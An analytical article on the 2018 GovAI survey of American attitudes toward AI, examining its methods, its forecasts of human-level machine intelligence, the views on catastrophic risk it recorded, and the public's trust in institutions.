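# The 2018 GovAI Survey of American Attitudes Toward AI and Catastrophic Risk

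## What was the 2018 survey, and how was it carried out?

The 2018 GovAI survey was an online poll of 2,000 American adults about artificial intelligence (AI). It covered jobs, weapons, privacy, trust in institutions, and the prospect of machines that match people at most kinds of work. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran it in June 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Zhang was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe directed the center. The polling firm YouGov supplied the respondents, and the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded the work. Zhang and Dafoe published the results in January 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*.

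Zhang and Dafoe thought the public would come to influence AI policy, as it already influenced American policy on immigration, trade and climate change. They also thought that hardly anyone in the policy debate knew what the public believed. They chose to cover many subjects rather than a few in depth. Zhang explained in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the survey, that earlier polls had tended to stick to one subject, such as automation and the future of work.

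Earlier polls had covered automation, robots and AI. The National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times between 1983 and 2003 whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. Pew Research Center polled on automation in 2016, the European Union's Eurobarometer on robots and AI in 2017, and Morning Consult, Gallup and the Brookings Institution on AI in 2017 and 2018. But the studies that Zhang and Dafoe cite on the arrival of human-level machines are mostly surveys of experts. The exception is a study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which also surveyed non-experts, but they were readers of a news article about AI and not a representative sample of any country.

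### Sample and weights

The survey ran from June 6 to June 14, 2018. The Center for the Governance of AI's online appendix describes how YouGov built the sample.

YouGov built a sampling frame to represent the adult population, using the 2016 American Community Survey, a very large household survey by the Census Bureau. It divided the survey into strata and drew people at random from each one. YouGov then interviewed 2,387 members of its online opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, and kept the 2,000 who best matched the frame on gender, age, race and education. If the frame included a 58-year-old white woman with some college education, for example, YouGov aimed to have a panel member like her in the sample.

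To correct the imbalance that remained after matching, YouGov weighted the responses, so some people's answers counted more than others'. It pooled the 2,000 respondents with the frame and fitted a logistic regression to estimate how likely each person was to belong to the frame, given their age, gender, race, years of education and region. It grouped these estimates, called propensity scores, into ten bands and adjusted the sample to fit the frame band by band. Finally, it adjusted the weights for 2016 presidential vote and for combinations of gender, age, race and education. It included the vote because a sample can have the right mix of ages and degrees and still lean toward one party. The unweighted sample included 699 Democrats and 470 Republicans, counting people who leaned toward either party.

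Weighting changed the results very little. On the question about support for developing AI, no answer's share differed by more than 0.3 percentage points between the raw and weighted figures. Matching had already made the sample closely resemble the target population, at least on the traits that YouGov measured.

Zhang and Dafoe also pre-registered "nearly all" of their analysis (*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). They filed a plan before looking at the data, which makes it harder to search for a significant result afterwards. One exception was a regression of support for AI on trust in institutions, which they labeled exploratory.

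### How many people answered each question

Only some questions went to all 2,000 respondents. To cover many subjects without tiring people, Zhang and Dafoe showed each respondent a few randomly chosen items from the longer lists. In the survey experiments, they gave each respondent one of several wordings.

| Question | What each person saw | Answers per item or wording |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI; all questions on high-level machine intelligence | The full question | 2,000 |
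| AI governance challenges | 5 of 13 | 738 to 807 |
| Trust in organizations to develop AI | 5 of 15 | 597 to 730 |
| Whether AI or robots need careful management | 1 of 3 wordings | 656 to 677 |
| Global risks | 5 of 15 | 573 to 1,073 |
| U.S.-China arms race | 1 of 4 texts | 492 to 510 |

The number of respondents per risk in the global-risk row is oddly uneven. An even split would have given each risk about 667 respondents, and most came close, but 1,073 people were asked about food crises and only 573 about harmful consequences of AI. The uneven split does not bias the answers as long as the assignment was random, but it leaves the AI item with the fewest respondents on the list.

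In a simple random sample, an answer near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points with 2,000 respondents, 3.8 points with 650 and 4.1 points with 573. The margin is about 7 points for the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering, even on questions that everyone answered. Sampling error could therefore explain small gaps between neighboring items.

### What respondents read

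Before asking about support for AI, Zhang and Dafoe defined it as "computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence", and added that such systems can work without explicit human instructions. Each respondent then saw five current uses of AI, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation, spam filtering, skin cancer diagnosis and film recommendations. The list did not include weapons, and most of the uses sound helpful or harmless, which may have raised support slightly.

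The survey defined AI after the opening questions about global risks, so the 573 people who rated AI as a global risk relied on whatever idea of AI they already had.

Respondents read that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines can do almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than today's median human at each task. These tasks included asking subtle common-sense questions, such as those a travel agent would ask, but respondents were told to ignore jobs that law or custom reserves for people, such as serving on a jury. Zhang and Dafoe regarded HLMI as equivalent to what many would call human-level machine intelligence. Because the comparison is with the median person at each task, a machine could meet the definition without outdoing leading experts at anything.

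### The probability scale and the "don't know" rule

The questions about likelihood, including the HLMI forecasts, were worded as instructions to move a slider between 0% and 100%, but the published answers fall into seven bands: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and over 95%. In their calculations, Zhang and Dafoe used each band's midpoint: 2.5, 12.5, 30, 50, 70, 87.5 and 97.5%. Answers of 42% and 58% would therefore both count as 50%.

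Almost every question also offered "I don't know" as an answer. The topline, the table of how many people chose each answer, lists these responses separately. For averages, medians and regressions, Zhang and Dafoe replaced each "don't know" or skipped answer with the weighted mean of the other answers to that question, a method called mean imputation. When more than 10% of the answers to a question were "don't know" or skipped, the regressions also included a variable marking which answers had been replaced.

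Counting each "I don't know" as the mean of the other answers doesn't change the mean, but it can change the median. Suppose seven people forecast an event, and five of them give answers coded as 30, 50, 50, 70 and 87.5%, which have a median of 50% and a mean of 57.5%. The other two choose "I don't know", so each is counted as 57.5%. The seven values are then 30, 50, 50, 57.5, 57.5, 70 and 87.5%, with a median of 57.5%. That is 7.5 points higher than before, and it isn't an answer anyone could have chosen.

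The survey's headline forecast of a median 54% chance of HLMI by 2028 is an imputed value, since 54 is not one of the seven codes. Imputation also clusters values in the middle, which makes the public appear to agree more than it did.

Zhang and Dafoe took guidance on missing answers from the standard operating procedures of Donald Green's laboratory at Columbia University. Coppock and Green's *Green-Lab-SOP* describes these as an experimental research group's defaults for decisions that a pre-analysis plan leaves open. Experimenters mostly compare averages between groups. Filling in missing answers with the same value in every group does limited harm to those comparisons, because it pulls the averages slightly closer together, but it is much less suitable for a median forecast.

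### How far to trust the sample

Some respondents clearly rushed. The median completion time was 13 minutes and the mean was 105, presumably because some people left the survey open for hours. An odd result led Zhang and Dafoe to check whether respondents were paying attention. Among those asked which products use robotics, only 62% selected social robots and 68% selected industrial robots, although both have "robots" in the name.

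They then regressed the number of products ticked on completion time in minutes and distance from the median time. The coefficients were 0.14 and −0.14. Above the median, the two effects cancel, so very slow respondents ticked about as many products as typical ones. Below it, they add up, and each minute less was associated with about 0.28 fewer products ticked. A person who finished in 3 minutes would tick nearly three fewer than a person who took 13. Zhang and Dafoe had suspected both very fast and very slow respondents of inattention, but these results suggest the problem was almost entirely among the fast ones. They kept all 2,000 people in the analysis.

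Later research on opt-in panels gives more reason to worry about such respondents. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) drew on more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources, four of them opt-in panels or crowdsourcing sites and two recruited by mail from random samples of home addresses. Pew judged about 4% to 7% of respondents in the opt-in sources to be bogus, meaning that they made no sincere effort to answer. They tended to pick positive answers rather than click at random, which most distorts estimates of rare attitudes and behaviors. Pew later noted that opt-in polls have overstated support for political violence and the share of people who swallowed bleach to ward off COVID-19. In a 2023 benchmarking study, Pew also found that errors for respondents who claimed to be young or Hispanic were, on average, nearly twice as large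 as for the population as a whole.

YouGov's own panel has this problem too. In December 2023, a poll by The Economist and YouGov reported that one in five young Americans think the Holocaust is a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) called that result "almost certainly wrong". When Pew Research Center surveyed a panel recruited by random sampling, very few young people denied the Holocaust, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*. Matching doesn't prevent this problem, because a person who falsely claims to be 22 to qualify for a reward enters the sample as a 22-year-old.

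A matched sample like this one is still reasonably defensible. Matching and weighting correct the worst imbalances in a volunteer panel, such as too many graduates or too few older people. The method was also common at the time. In 2019, opt-in polls made up more than 80% of the public polls tracking measures such as presidential approval. It is also reassuring that an outside poll with different wording found a similar margin of support. Morning Consult found in 2017 that 51% of Americans supported continuing AI research and 31% opposed it, a gap of 20 points. Zhang and Dafoe found 41% in support of developing AI and 22% against, a gap of 19.

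Bogus answers could distort the survey's small percentages much more than its large ones. If 7% of respondents, the top of Pew's range, were bogus and all gave the answer being counted, the share of sincere respondents who agreed that AI or robots need careful management would be about 81% instead of 82%. The share who expected HLMI to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" would be about 5% instead of 12%. This is a worst case, and Pew measured its rates on other samples, but it suggests that the large percentages can be read with some confidence and the small ones are rough. Comparisons between age groups also need extra care.

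Zhang and Dafoe described their findings as "more suggestive than conclusive" and wrote that the findings raised more questions than they answered. They mostly limited themselves to reporting the numbers.

### Publication and data

The January 2019 report contains the full question wording and the overall results for each item, both weighted and raw. The later paper, written for a 2020 conference, uses the same data but covers only the 13 governance challenges and trust in the organizations that might build or manage AI. According to the Center for the Governance of AI, Zhang and Dafoe also put the survey responses and their analysis code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so anyone can recalculate the forecasts without the "don't know" rule.

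## How soon did Americans expect human-level AI, and how many expected catastrophe?

Zhang and Dafoe asked all 2,000 respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was to exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the survey's online edition from the Center for the Governance of AI, reports median forecasts of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The same respondents then said whether they supported developing HLMI and whether they expected it to be good or bad for humanity.

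### The 54% forecast

The topline results in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* are detailed enough to recalculate the forecasts without the "don't know" rule. The table below gives the weighted percentage of respondents who chose each band. The mean and the last row are calculated from those percentages.

| Chance that HLMI will exist | By 2028 | By 2038 | By 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
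| Under 5% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 5–20% | 8.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 20–40% | 14.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 40–60% | 20.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 |
| 60–80% | 21.1 | 18.2 | 12.3 |
| 80–95% | 10.7 | 22.3 | 14.4 |
| Over 95% | 7.4 | 17.9 | 40.9 |
| Don't know or skipped | 13.0 | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| Mean of the forecasts given | 54.1% | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| Published median | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| Median of the forecasts given | 50% | 70% | 87.5% |

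The published median for 2028 falls among the 13% of respondents who said "I don't know" or skipped the question. Zhang and Dafoe counted them at 54.1%, the mean of the other answers. In order from lowest forecast to highest, the first 47.8% of respondents chose 50% or lower, and the 13% come next, bringing the total to 60.8%. Without the people who gave no forecast, the median is in the 40–60% band, which the questionnaire labeled "equally likely as unlikely".

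The published median for 2038 also falls among the recoded answers, but this doesn't change the result, because the mean of 70.4% rounds to 70%, the same as the median of the real forecasts. The 2068 median is a real answer under either method.

The median respondent called HLMI by 2028 a toss-up. The figure "54%" is only four percentage points from even odds, but it makes it sound as if that person had made a considered estimate and thought HLMI more likely than not. Opinion did lean toward an early arrival. Among people who gave a forecast for 2028, 45% chose a probability band above 60% and 32% chose one below 40%.

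### Comparison with AI researchers

The public expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner than experts did. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median expert estimate of a 50% chance by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues, including Zhang and Dafoe, surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and estimated a 50% chance by 2061. Zhang and Dafoe processed the public's answers in the same way and got a 50% chance by 2026.

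The method fits a gamma distribution, from a flexible family of curves that rise from zero toward 100%, to each person's three forecasts. It then averages everyone's curves and takes the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

The earliest year that respondents to the 2018 survey considered was 2028, and none of them named 2026. Their mean forecast for 2028 was 54%. The averaged curve should pass close to that point, so it must reach 50% somewhat earlier, though how much earlier depends on the shape of the fitted curves. The 2026 date is therefore largely a restatement of the 2028 forecast, not separate evidence that people expected HLMI soon.

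The comparison is also open to objection because the two groups answered different questions. The public's version of HLMI only had to outperform the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks. The researchers' version had to do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers, according to the wording that *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives for a later round of the same survey. Machines could meet the public's standard years earlier, so the difference in wording alone could explain some of the 35-year gap.

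Zhang and Dafoe doubted that it explained much, because they thought the gap was too large and had found similar results in a pilot survey that, they wrote, used the researchers' definition. They ran the pilot on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk in July 2017. The median American in the pilot gave a 44% chance by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067.

But the pilot definition they published differs from the researchers' definition. It describes systems that "can operate with the intelligence of an average human being" and complete tasks as successfully as the average person can. That is no stricter than the 2018 definition, and arguably looser, since the machine only has to equal an average person. Zhang repeated the claim about the pilot in the January 2019 podcast. With this wording, though, the pilot can't show how the public would have answered the researchers' question.

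The size of the gap is not decisive either, because researchers' own forecasts depend heavily on wording. Researchers give much later dates when asked about "full automation of labor" than about HLMI. Zhang and others changed the definition of HLMI when they surveyed researchers again in 2019, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of the 2019 survey as not directly comparable with the 2016 one.

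Comparisons within a single study are more informative. In Toby Walsh's study, the median AI expert gave 2061 as the year with a 50% chance of HLMI and the median non-expert gave 2039, a gap of 22 years. In the 2018 survey, respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave HLMI a mean 48% chance of arriving by 2028, against 55% for everyone else. For 2068, the means were 69% and 81%. Only 195 respondents had such degrees, and few of them can have been AI researchers. Still, people with technical knowledge forecast slower progress in both studies, so the difference between experts and the public was probably real, even if 35 years overstates it.

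Zhang suggested on the podcast that the public might have a different idea of what AI is, or might not understand what AI research involves. Both explanations assume that the experts were closer to the truth.

### Later forecasts

Researchers have since moved toward the public's view. Their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was still 2060 in 2022 but 2047 a year later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. The later figure comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions as in 2016. Some of the change could reflect who answered, since AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues in 2023 and from two in 2022, but the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may also have contributed.

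Researchers kept underestimating AI after that. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

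In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They meant AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

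Outperforming top experts is a higher standard than outperforming the median person. But Lifland and colleagues describe such AI as able to automate all white-collar work, while the 2018 definition also includes manual jobs. The forecasts don't match exactly, but they are far closer to the public's 2026 than to the researchers' 2061.

The answer scale makes it hard to establish that ordinary Americans saw in 2018 what the experts missed. The codes for its seven bands average exactly 50%, so people clicking at random would have produced a mean forecast of 50% for 2028, close to the actual mean of 54%. Many people also seem to choose the middle when they are unsure. On the same scale, respondents rated the chance that the United States and China could cooperate on five AI issues, and the 40–60% band was the most common answer for all five. People who choose the middle will give roughly even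 odds for the first date they see, so the public's 50% date might well have been later if Zhang and Dafoe had first asked about 20 years ahead instead of 10.

The mean forecast rose to 70% for 2038 and 80% for 2068, which shows that respondents were not simply clicking at random. But people don't need to know anything about AI to see that an invention is more likely to exist in 50 years than in 10. A few respondents were inconsistent even on this point. The number who gave HLMI less than a 5% chance rose from 29 for 2038 to 46 for 2068, although a longer wait can't make its arrival less likely.

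More recent forecasts also suggest that the public had no special foresight. Todd compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. These were different people from those surveyed in 2018, and they answered narrower questions, such as how AI would score on particular tests. Still, if the public had understood the pace of AI in 2018, it should not have been among the groups that underestimated progress the most in 2025.

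The shift in expert opinion makes 2061 a weaker standard for judging the public. By 2023 the researchers had moved their own forecast 14 years earlier, so much of what looked like a public misunderstanding of AI in 2019 may have been the researchers' error.

### Support for developing HLMI

Americans were almost evenly divided on whether to develop high-level machine intelligence (HLMI): 31% supported it, 27% opposed it, 29% were neutral and 12% didn't know. On a five-point scale, average support was 0.24 points lower for HLMI than for AI in general, with a margin of error of 0.04. People who supported one tended to support the other (correlation 0.61).

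Support for HLMI varied most by income, gender and technical experience. Zhang and Dafoe found that 47% of people with household incomes above $100,000 supported it, compared with 24% of those with incomes below $30,000. Support was 45% among people with computer science or programming experience and 23% among those without, and 39% among men and 25% among women. All three differences remained in a regression that controlled for the other characteristics. Republicans were more supportive than independents, but the difference between Republicans and Democrats was not statistically significant.

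Women in the survey were more reluctant than men about advanced AI. Zhang and Dafoe drew attention to this result, which conflicts with some writers' argument that mainly men worry about advanced AI, either because of evolved psychology or because men are freer to ignore more immediate harms such as biased algorithms.

Among people equally supportive of AI in general, those with a four-year degree were more likely than others to oppose HLMI, and those aged 73 or older were more likely to support it. The pattern was the opposite for AI in general, where older and less educated people were more concerned. Zhang and Dafoe left this contrast for future work.

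### Expected outcome

Zhang and Dafoe then asked people to suppose that HLMI could be developed one day, and to say how positive or negative its overall long-run impact on humanity would be.

| Answer | Share of respondents | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% | 2 |
| On balance good | 21% | 1 |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 0 |
| On balance bad | 22% | −1 |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% | −2 |
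| Don't know | 18% | none |

More people expected HLMI to be harmful than beneficial, by 34% to 27%. Yet more people supported developing it than opposed it, so some who expected harm must have been neutral about development or in favor of it. Still, expected outcomes and support for development were closely correlated (0.69).

The meaning of the 12% figure depends on the wording of the worst option. Only that option named a concrete event, human extinction. "Extremely good" came with no example such as "possibly an end to disease". The worst option also combined two beliefs that a person could hold separately, that the outcome would be extremely bad and that it might be extinction. Someone who expected permanent dictatorship or mass poverty but thought extinction absurd had to either accept the mention of extinction or choose "on balance bad". The first choice would make the 12% too high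 as a measure of fear of extinction, and the second would make it too low as a measure of how many people expected something terrible.

The word "possibly" adds to the uncertainty because it covers both people who thought extinction was likely and people who merely couldn't rule it out. Zhang and Dafoe's executive summary reports that 12% thought HLMI would be "extremely bad," leading to possible human extinction. The word "leading" suggests that all of these respondents had extinction in mind. It is safer to say that 12% chose the worst of five outcomes, and that this option mentioned extinction.

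### The researchers' 9%

In the 2016 survey, AI researchers gave an average probability of 9% to an extremely bad outcome, including possible extinction, and 27% to an extremely good one. The public's 12% is a share of people rather than an average probability, so comparing it with the researchers' 9% doesn't show that the two groups were about equally worried.

Suppose 100 people all think an extremely bad outcome has a 9% chance and a moderately good one has a 60% chance. If a survey asks them how likely the extremely bad outcome is, their answers will average 9%, but if it asks them to choose the one outcome they expect, none of them will choose the extremely bad one.

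The public's answers are therefore compatible with an average probability of an extremely bad outcome anywhere from about 3% to about 57%, assuming everyone chose the outcome they thought most likely. About 14% of the people who gave an answer chose the worst of the five options, so each of them must have given it more than a 20% chance. Everyone else could have given it anything from zero to just under 50%.

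Because the questions differed, Zhang and Dafoe coded the outcomes in both sets of answers on a scale from −2 to 2. For the public, they averaged the codes of the chosen options, which gives −0.17. For each researcher, they multiplied the probability of each outcome by its code and summed the results. A researcher who split the odds evenly between "extremely good" and "more or less neutral" would score 1. They reported an average of 0.08 across all the researchers. On this measure, the public was slightly pessimistic and the researchers were slightly optimistic.

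The researchers' score of 0.08 is hard to reconcile with their other published figures. A 27% chance of an outcome worth 2 and a 9% chance of one worth −2 contribute 0.36. To bring the total down to 0.08, the researchers would have had to consider "on balance bad" 28 percentage points more likely than "on balance good". That would make bad outcomes more likely than good ones, yet Zhang and Dafoe wrote that the researchers expected more benefit than harm. The calculation may have averaged the five products of probability and value for each researcher instead of adding them, though this is a guess. If so, the correct score would be about 0.40, and the gap between researchers and the public would be more than twice as wide as reported.

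The codes are also arbitrary. Under them, an outcome that might include human extinction is only twice as bad as one that is bad on balance, and an equal chance of an extremely good outcome cancels it out. If the worst outcome were coded as −3, the researchers' reported average would fall from 0.08 to −0.01, so they too would be pessimistic on average.

The researchers' answers are also a decade old. In a new survey, more than half of the AI researchers polled favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

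## How did AI catastrophe rank among other concerns, and whom did people trust?

At the start of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe showed each respondent five of 15 global risks. They took the list from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2018* and simplified the descriptions. They defined a global risk as an uncertain event that could significantly harm at least 10% of the world's population. Respondents estimated the chance of each risk happening within ten years and rated its impact from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic).

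"Harmful consequences of AI" ranked near the bottom for both likelihood and impact. Respondents put its likelihood at 45% on average, tied with harmful consequences of synthetic biology for the lowest of the 15 risks, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. Its average impact rating was 2.29, and only failure to address climate change scored lower, at 2.25. Respondents gave natural disasters a 69% chance and an impact of 2.87. They thought the use of weapons of mass destruction only slightly more likely than harm from AI, at 49%, but rated its impact much higher, at 3.04.

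The published averages slightly overstate concern about AI. Zhang and Dafoe seem to have replaced each "don't know" with the average for all 15 risks, rather than the average for that risk. Among people who gave an answer, AI averaged about 44% for likelihood and 2.23 for impact, which leaves its place in the ranking unchanged.

One of two readings Zhang and Dafoe offered of this result in the Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* is that the average American may not have seen AI as a substantial global risk. They thought this would put the public at odds with some experts, and they saw a case for educating people about the danger. But one of the two expert assessments they cited was the World Economic Forum's. According to the paper's own footnote, the Forum's experts rated a combined category of harm from new technologies, including AI, geo-engineering and synthetic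 biology, as less likely and less damaging than other risks, so on this evidence the public was close to the experts.

The other reading is that people worried about advanced AI but expected the danger to be more than ten years away. This fits the answers to the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which asked about the long run. There, 34% predicted a bad outcome. Each reading could also be true of some people. Of those asked about AI as a global risk, 28% gave it less than a 20% chance and 16% gave it more than an 80% chance.

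### The 80% inference

Zhang and Dafoe then combined the 45% risk with the median forecast of a 54% chance of HLMI by 2028. If AI can cause a global catastrophe only through HLMI, the chance of catastrophe by 2028 is the chance of HLMI by then times the chance of catastrophe if HLMI arrives. Dividing 0.45 by 0.54 gives 0.83 for the latter, and they reported an implied risk of 80%.

This would be an extraordinary level of fear, but the calculation depends on an assumption respondents had no reason to share. The AI item mentioned harm to the economy and the environment as well as to people, and it didn't mention HLMI. Someone thinking of mass unemployment, or of cyber attacks using the AI of 2018, could give the item a high probability without expecting human-level machines.

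Even a modest risk from ordinary AI changes the implied risk if HLMI arrives. Suppose people saw a 30% chance of global harm without HLMI. The chance of having no HLMI in 2028 is 46%, so that scenario accounts for about 14 points of the 45% total. The remaining 31 points imply a 58% risk if HLMI arrives. If people saw a 45% risk without HLMI, the risk with it would also be 45%.

The calculation also takes the percentages literally, which Zhang and Dafoe warn against. The average answers imply that about eight of the 15 global risks would happen within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may believe the world is in a worse state than it is, or may have centered their answers on the middle of the scale. The second explanation would especially weaken the 80% figure, because a person who chose the 40–60% band for both AI harm and HLMI, perhaps just to express uncertainty, would have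 an implied risk of 100%.

The figure also fits badly with what people expected from HLMI. An average risk of 80% is possible only if at least 60% of people put the risk above 50%. Yet only 34% of respondents, or 42% of those who gave an answer, expected HLMI to be bad for humanity. The two results could both be true if many people expected serious harm at first and a good outcome in the long run. But a simpler explanation than that most Americans thought this is that the assumption and the answer scale produced the 80% figure. AI's low ranking is more reliable, because respondents rated all 15 risks on the same scale.

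### Thirteen governance challenges

Later in the survey, each respondent read short descriptions of five of 13 AI governance challenges, such as biased hiring algorithms, unsafe self-driving cars and lethal autonomous weapons. For each challenge, respondents estimated the chance that it would affect large numbers of people within ten years, first in the United States and then around the world. They also rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

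Respondents thought problems already in the news were the most likely. They gave AI-assisted surveillance a 69% chance of affecting large numbers of Americans, the same as AI used to spread fake and harmful content. Data privacy got 67% and cyber attacks 66%. Value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, got 60%, and critical AI systems failure got 55%.

The importance ratings are harder to interpret. Critical failure had the lowest rating of all 13 challenges, at 2.47, compared with 2.55 for value alignment. Yet the description of critical failure involved military systems and infrastructure, and included a warning that accidents could kill at least 10% of humanity, or about 760 million people in 2018. The description of value alignment gave the example of an AI system physically harming people while doing its job.

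Zhang and Dafoe's explanation is that people gave less importance to problems they thought unlikely. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is worse than a robot injuring its user, but managing it may seem less urgent if it probably won't happen. They thought the same reasoning might explain why respondents gave synthetic biology and climate change low impact scores in the global-risk question.

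The survey data only weakly support this explanation. Respondents gave critical failure a 55% chance, only five points below value alignment, and that difference is far too small to offset the difference in the number of deaths. They rated autonomous weapons about as likely as critical failure but gave them the third-highest importance rating, 2.58. Across all 13 challenges, the correlation between likelihood in the United States and importance is only about 0.4.

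Respondents may instead have ignored the death toll. The question was how likely the "challenge" was to affect large numbers of people, so someone could answer 55% while thinking of power cuts. This would also explain an inconsistency in the answers. A disaster caused by AI can't be more likely than harm from AI of any kind, yet respondents gave critical AI failure a 58% chance of affecting large numbers of people around the world and harmful consequences of AI in general only 45%.

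The importance scale also left little room to distinguish between serious problems. All 13 averages fall between 2.47 and 2.62, and more than half of respondents gave each challenge the highest rating, "very important". Respondents didn't have to choose between challenges or give anything up to manage one. The gap between critical failure and value alignment is barely larger than sampling error could produce, so critical failure's last place is weak evidence that people were indifferent to mass death.

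Differences between groups of people were much larger. About 85% of those aged 73 or older rated the challenges "very important", compared with 40% of those under 38. People with computer science or engineering degrees also gave lower ratings than others.

In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues put a similar question to machine learning researchers, and they reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents also rated nearly every challenge about 2.5 out of 3, but critical AI failure was among their top five. They considered it slightly more important than the public did, and value alignment less important.

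The public and the researchers disagreed most about AI competition between the United States and China. The public rated preventing a US-China AI arms race at 2.52, while the researchers rated "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" at 1.77. The difference in wording may explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also suggested that researchers might think the risks are real but doubt that careful management by companies and governments could reduce them.

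Although researchers gave value alignment a lower rating, 68% of them said in the same survey that safety research should have a higher priority, compared with 49% in the 2016 survey of researchers. Some of the 19-point rise may come from the wording, because Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of safety research. Theirs included making AI "more robust" and "more trustworthy", goals that a researcher could support without fearing a catastrophe. The 2016 definition excluded work aimed mainly at making AI more capable.

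### Trust in institutions

Respondents wanted someone to manage AI's problems but had limited confidence in the organizations that might do it. Zhang and Dafoe asked how much confidence people had in various organizations to develop AI in the public's best interests, and then to manage its development and use. The table gives the share with "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence, calculated from the topline results.

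| Organization | To develop AI | To manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | Not asked |
| U.S. military | 49% | Not asked |
| Technology companies | 44% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 38% |
| Nonprofit AI research organization (e.g., OpenAI) | 40% | Not asked |
| Partnership on AI | Not asked | 39% |
| United Nations | Not asked | 29% |
| U.S. federal government | Not asked | 27% |
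| Facebook | 19% | 21% |

People had more confidence in technology companies than in the federal government to manage AI. Zhang and Dafoe's text gives 41% for companies and 26% for the government, each about a point lower than the topline answers add up to. Each of the five named companies scored lower than the general category, but Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon still scored higher than the federal government. So the companies' lead wasn't just due to the phrase "technology companies" being too vague to bring a particular scandal to mind.

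Zhang and Dafoe asked about the military developing AI, not managing it, so its high rating doesn't show support for military control of AI. The rating also partly reflects the military's general reputation. Zhang and colleagues cite a poll in which 83% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public interest. Compared with that, the military's 49% rating for developing AI looks more like caution about AI than enthusiasm.

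Facebook came last on both lists, and 41% of those asked had no confidence in it to develop AI. The survey took place two months after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained Facebook users' data. The scandal wasn't the whole cause of the low confidence, since Zhang and Dafoe had already found much lower confidence in Facebook than in other organizations in their July 2017 pilot.

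In Zhang and Dafoe's exploratory regression, trust in companies, international bodies or the U.S. government did not predict whether a respondent supported developing AI. Earlier studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people who trusted the institutions responsible were more accepting of the technology. The different result for AI may be specific to 2018, when many respondents didn't recognize the AI in products they already used, such as Google Search.

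Researchers surveyed in 2019 ranked institutions very differently from the public. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the United States gave the U.S. military an average trust rating of 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56. Researchers gave the United Nations 1.74, compared with 1.06 from the public. They trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations most and, like the public, trusted Facebook least among American technology companies.

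The gap over the military is better evidence of a real disagreement than the gap over the United Nations, because the United Nations score includes answers from researchers in many countries, while the public sample was entirely American. Unlike the public, the researchers were also asked to imagine each organization in a position to "strongly shape" advanced AI, which may have made them more wary. Still, 31% of them distrusted at least one military use enough to say they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

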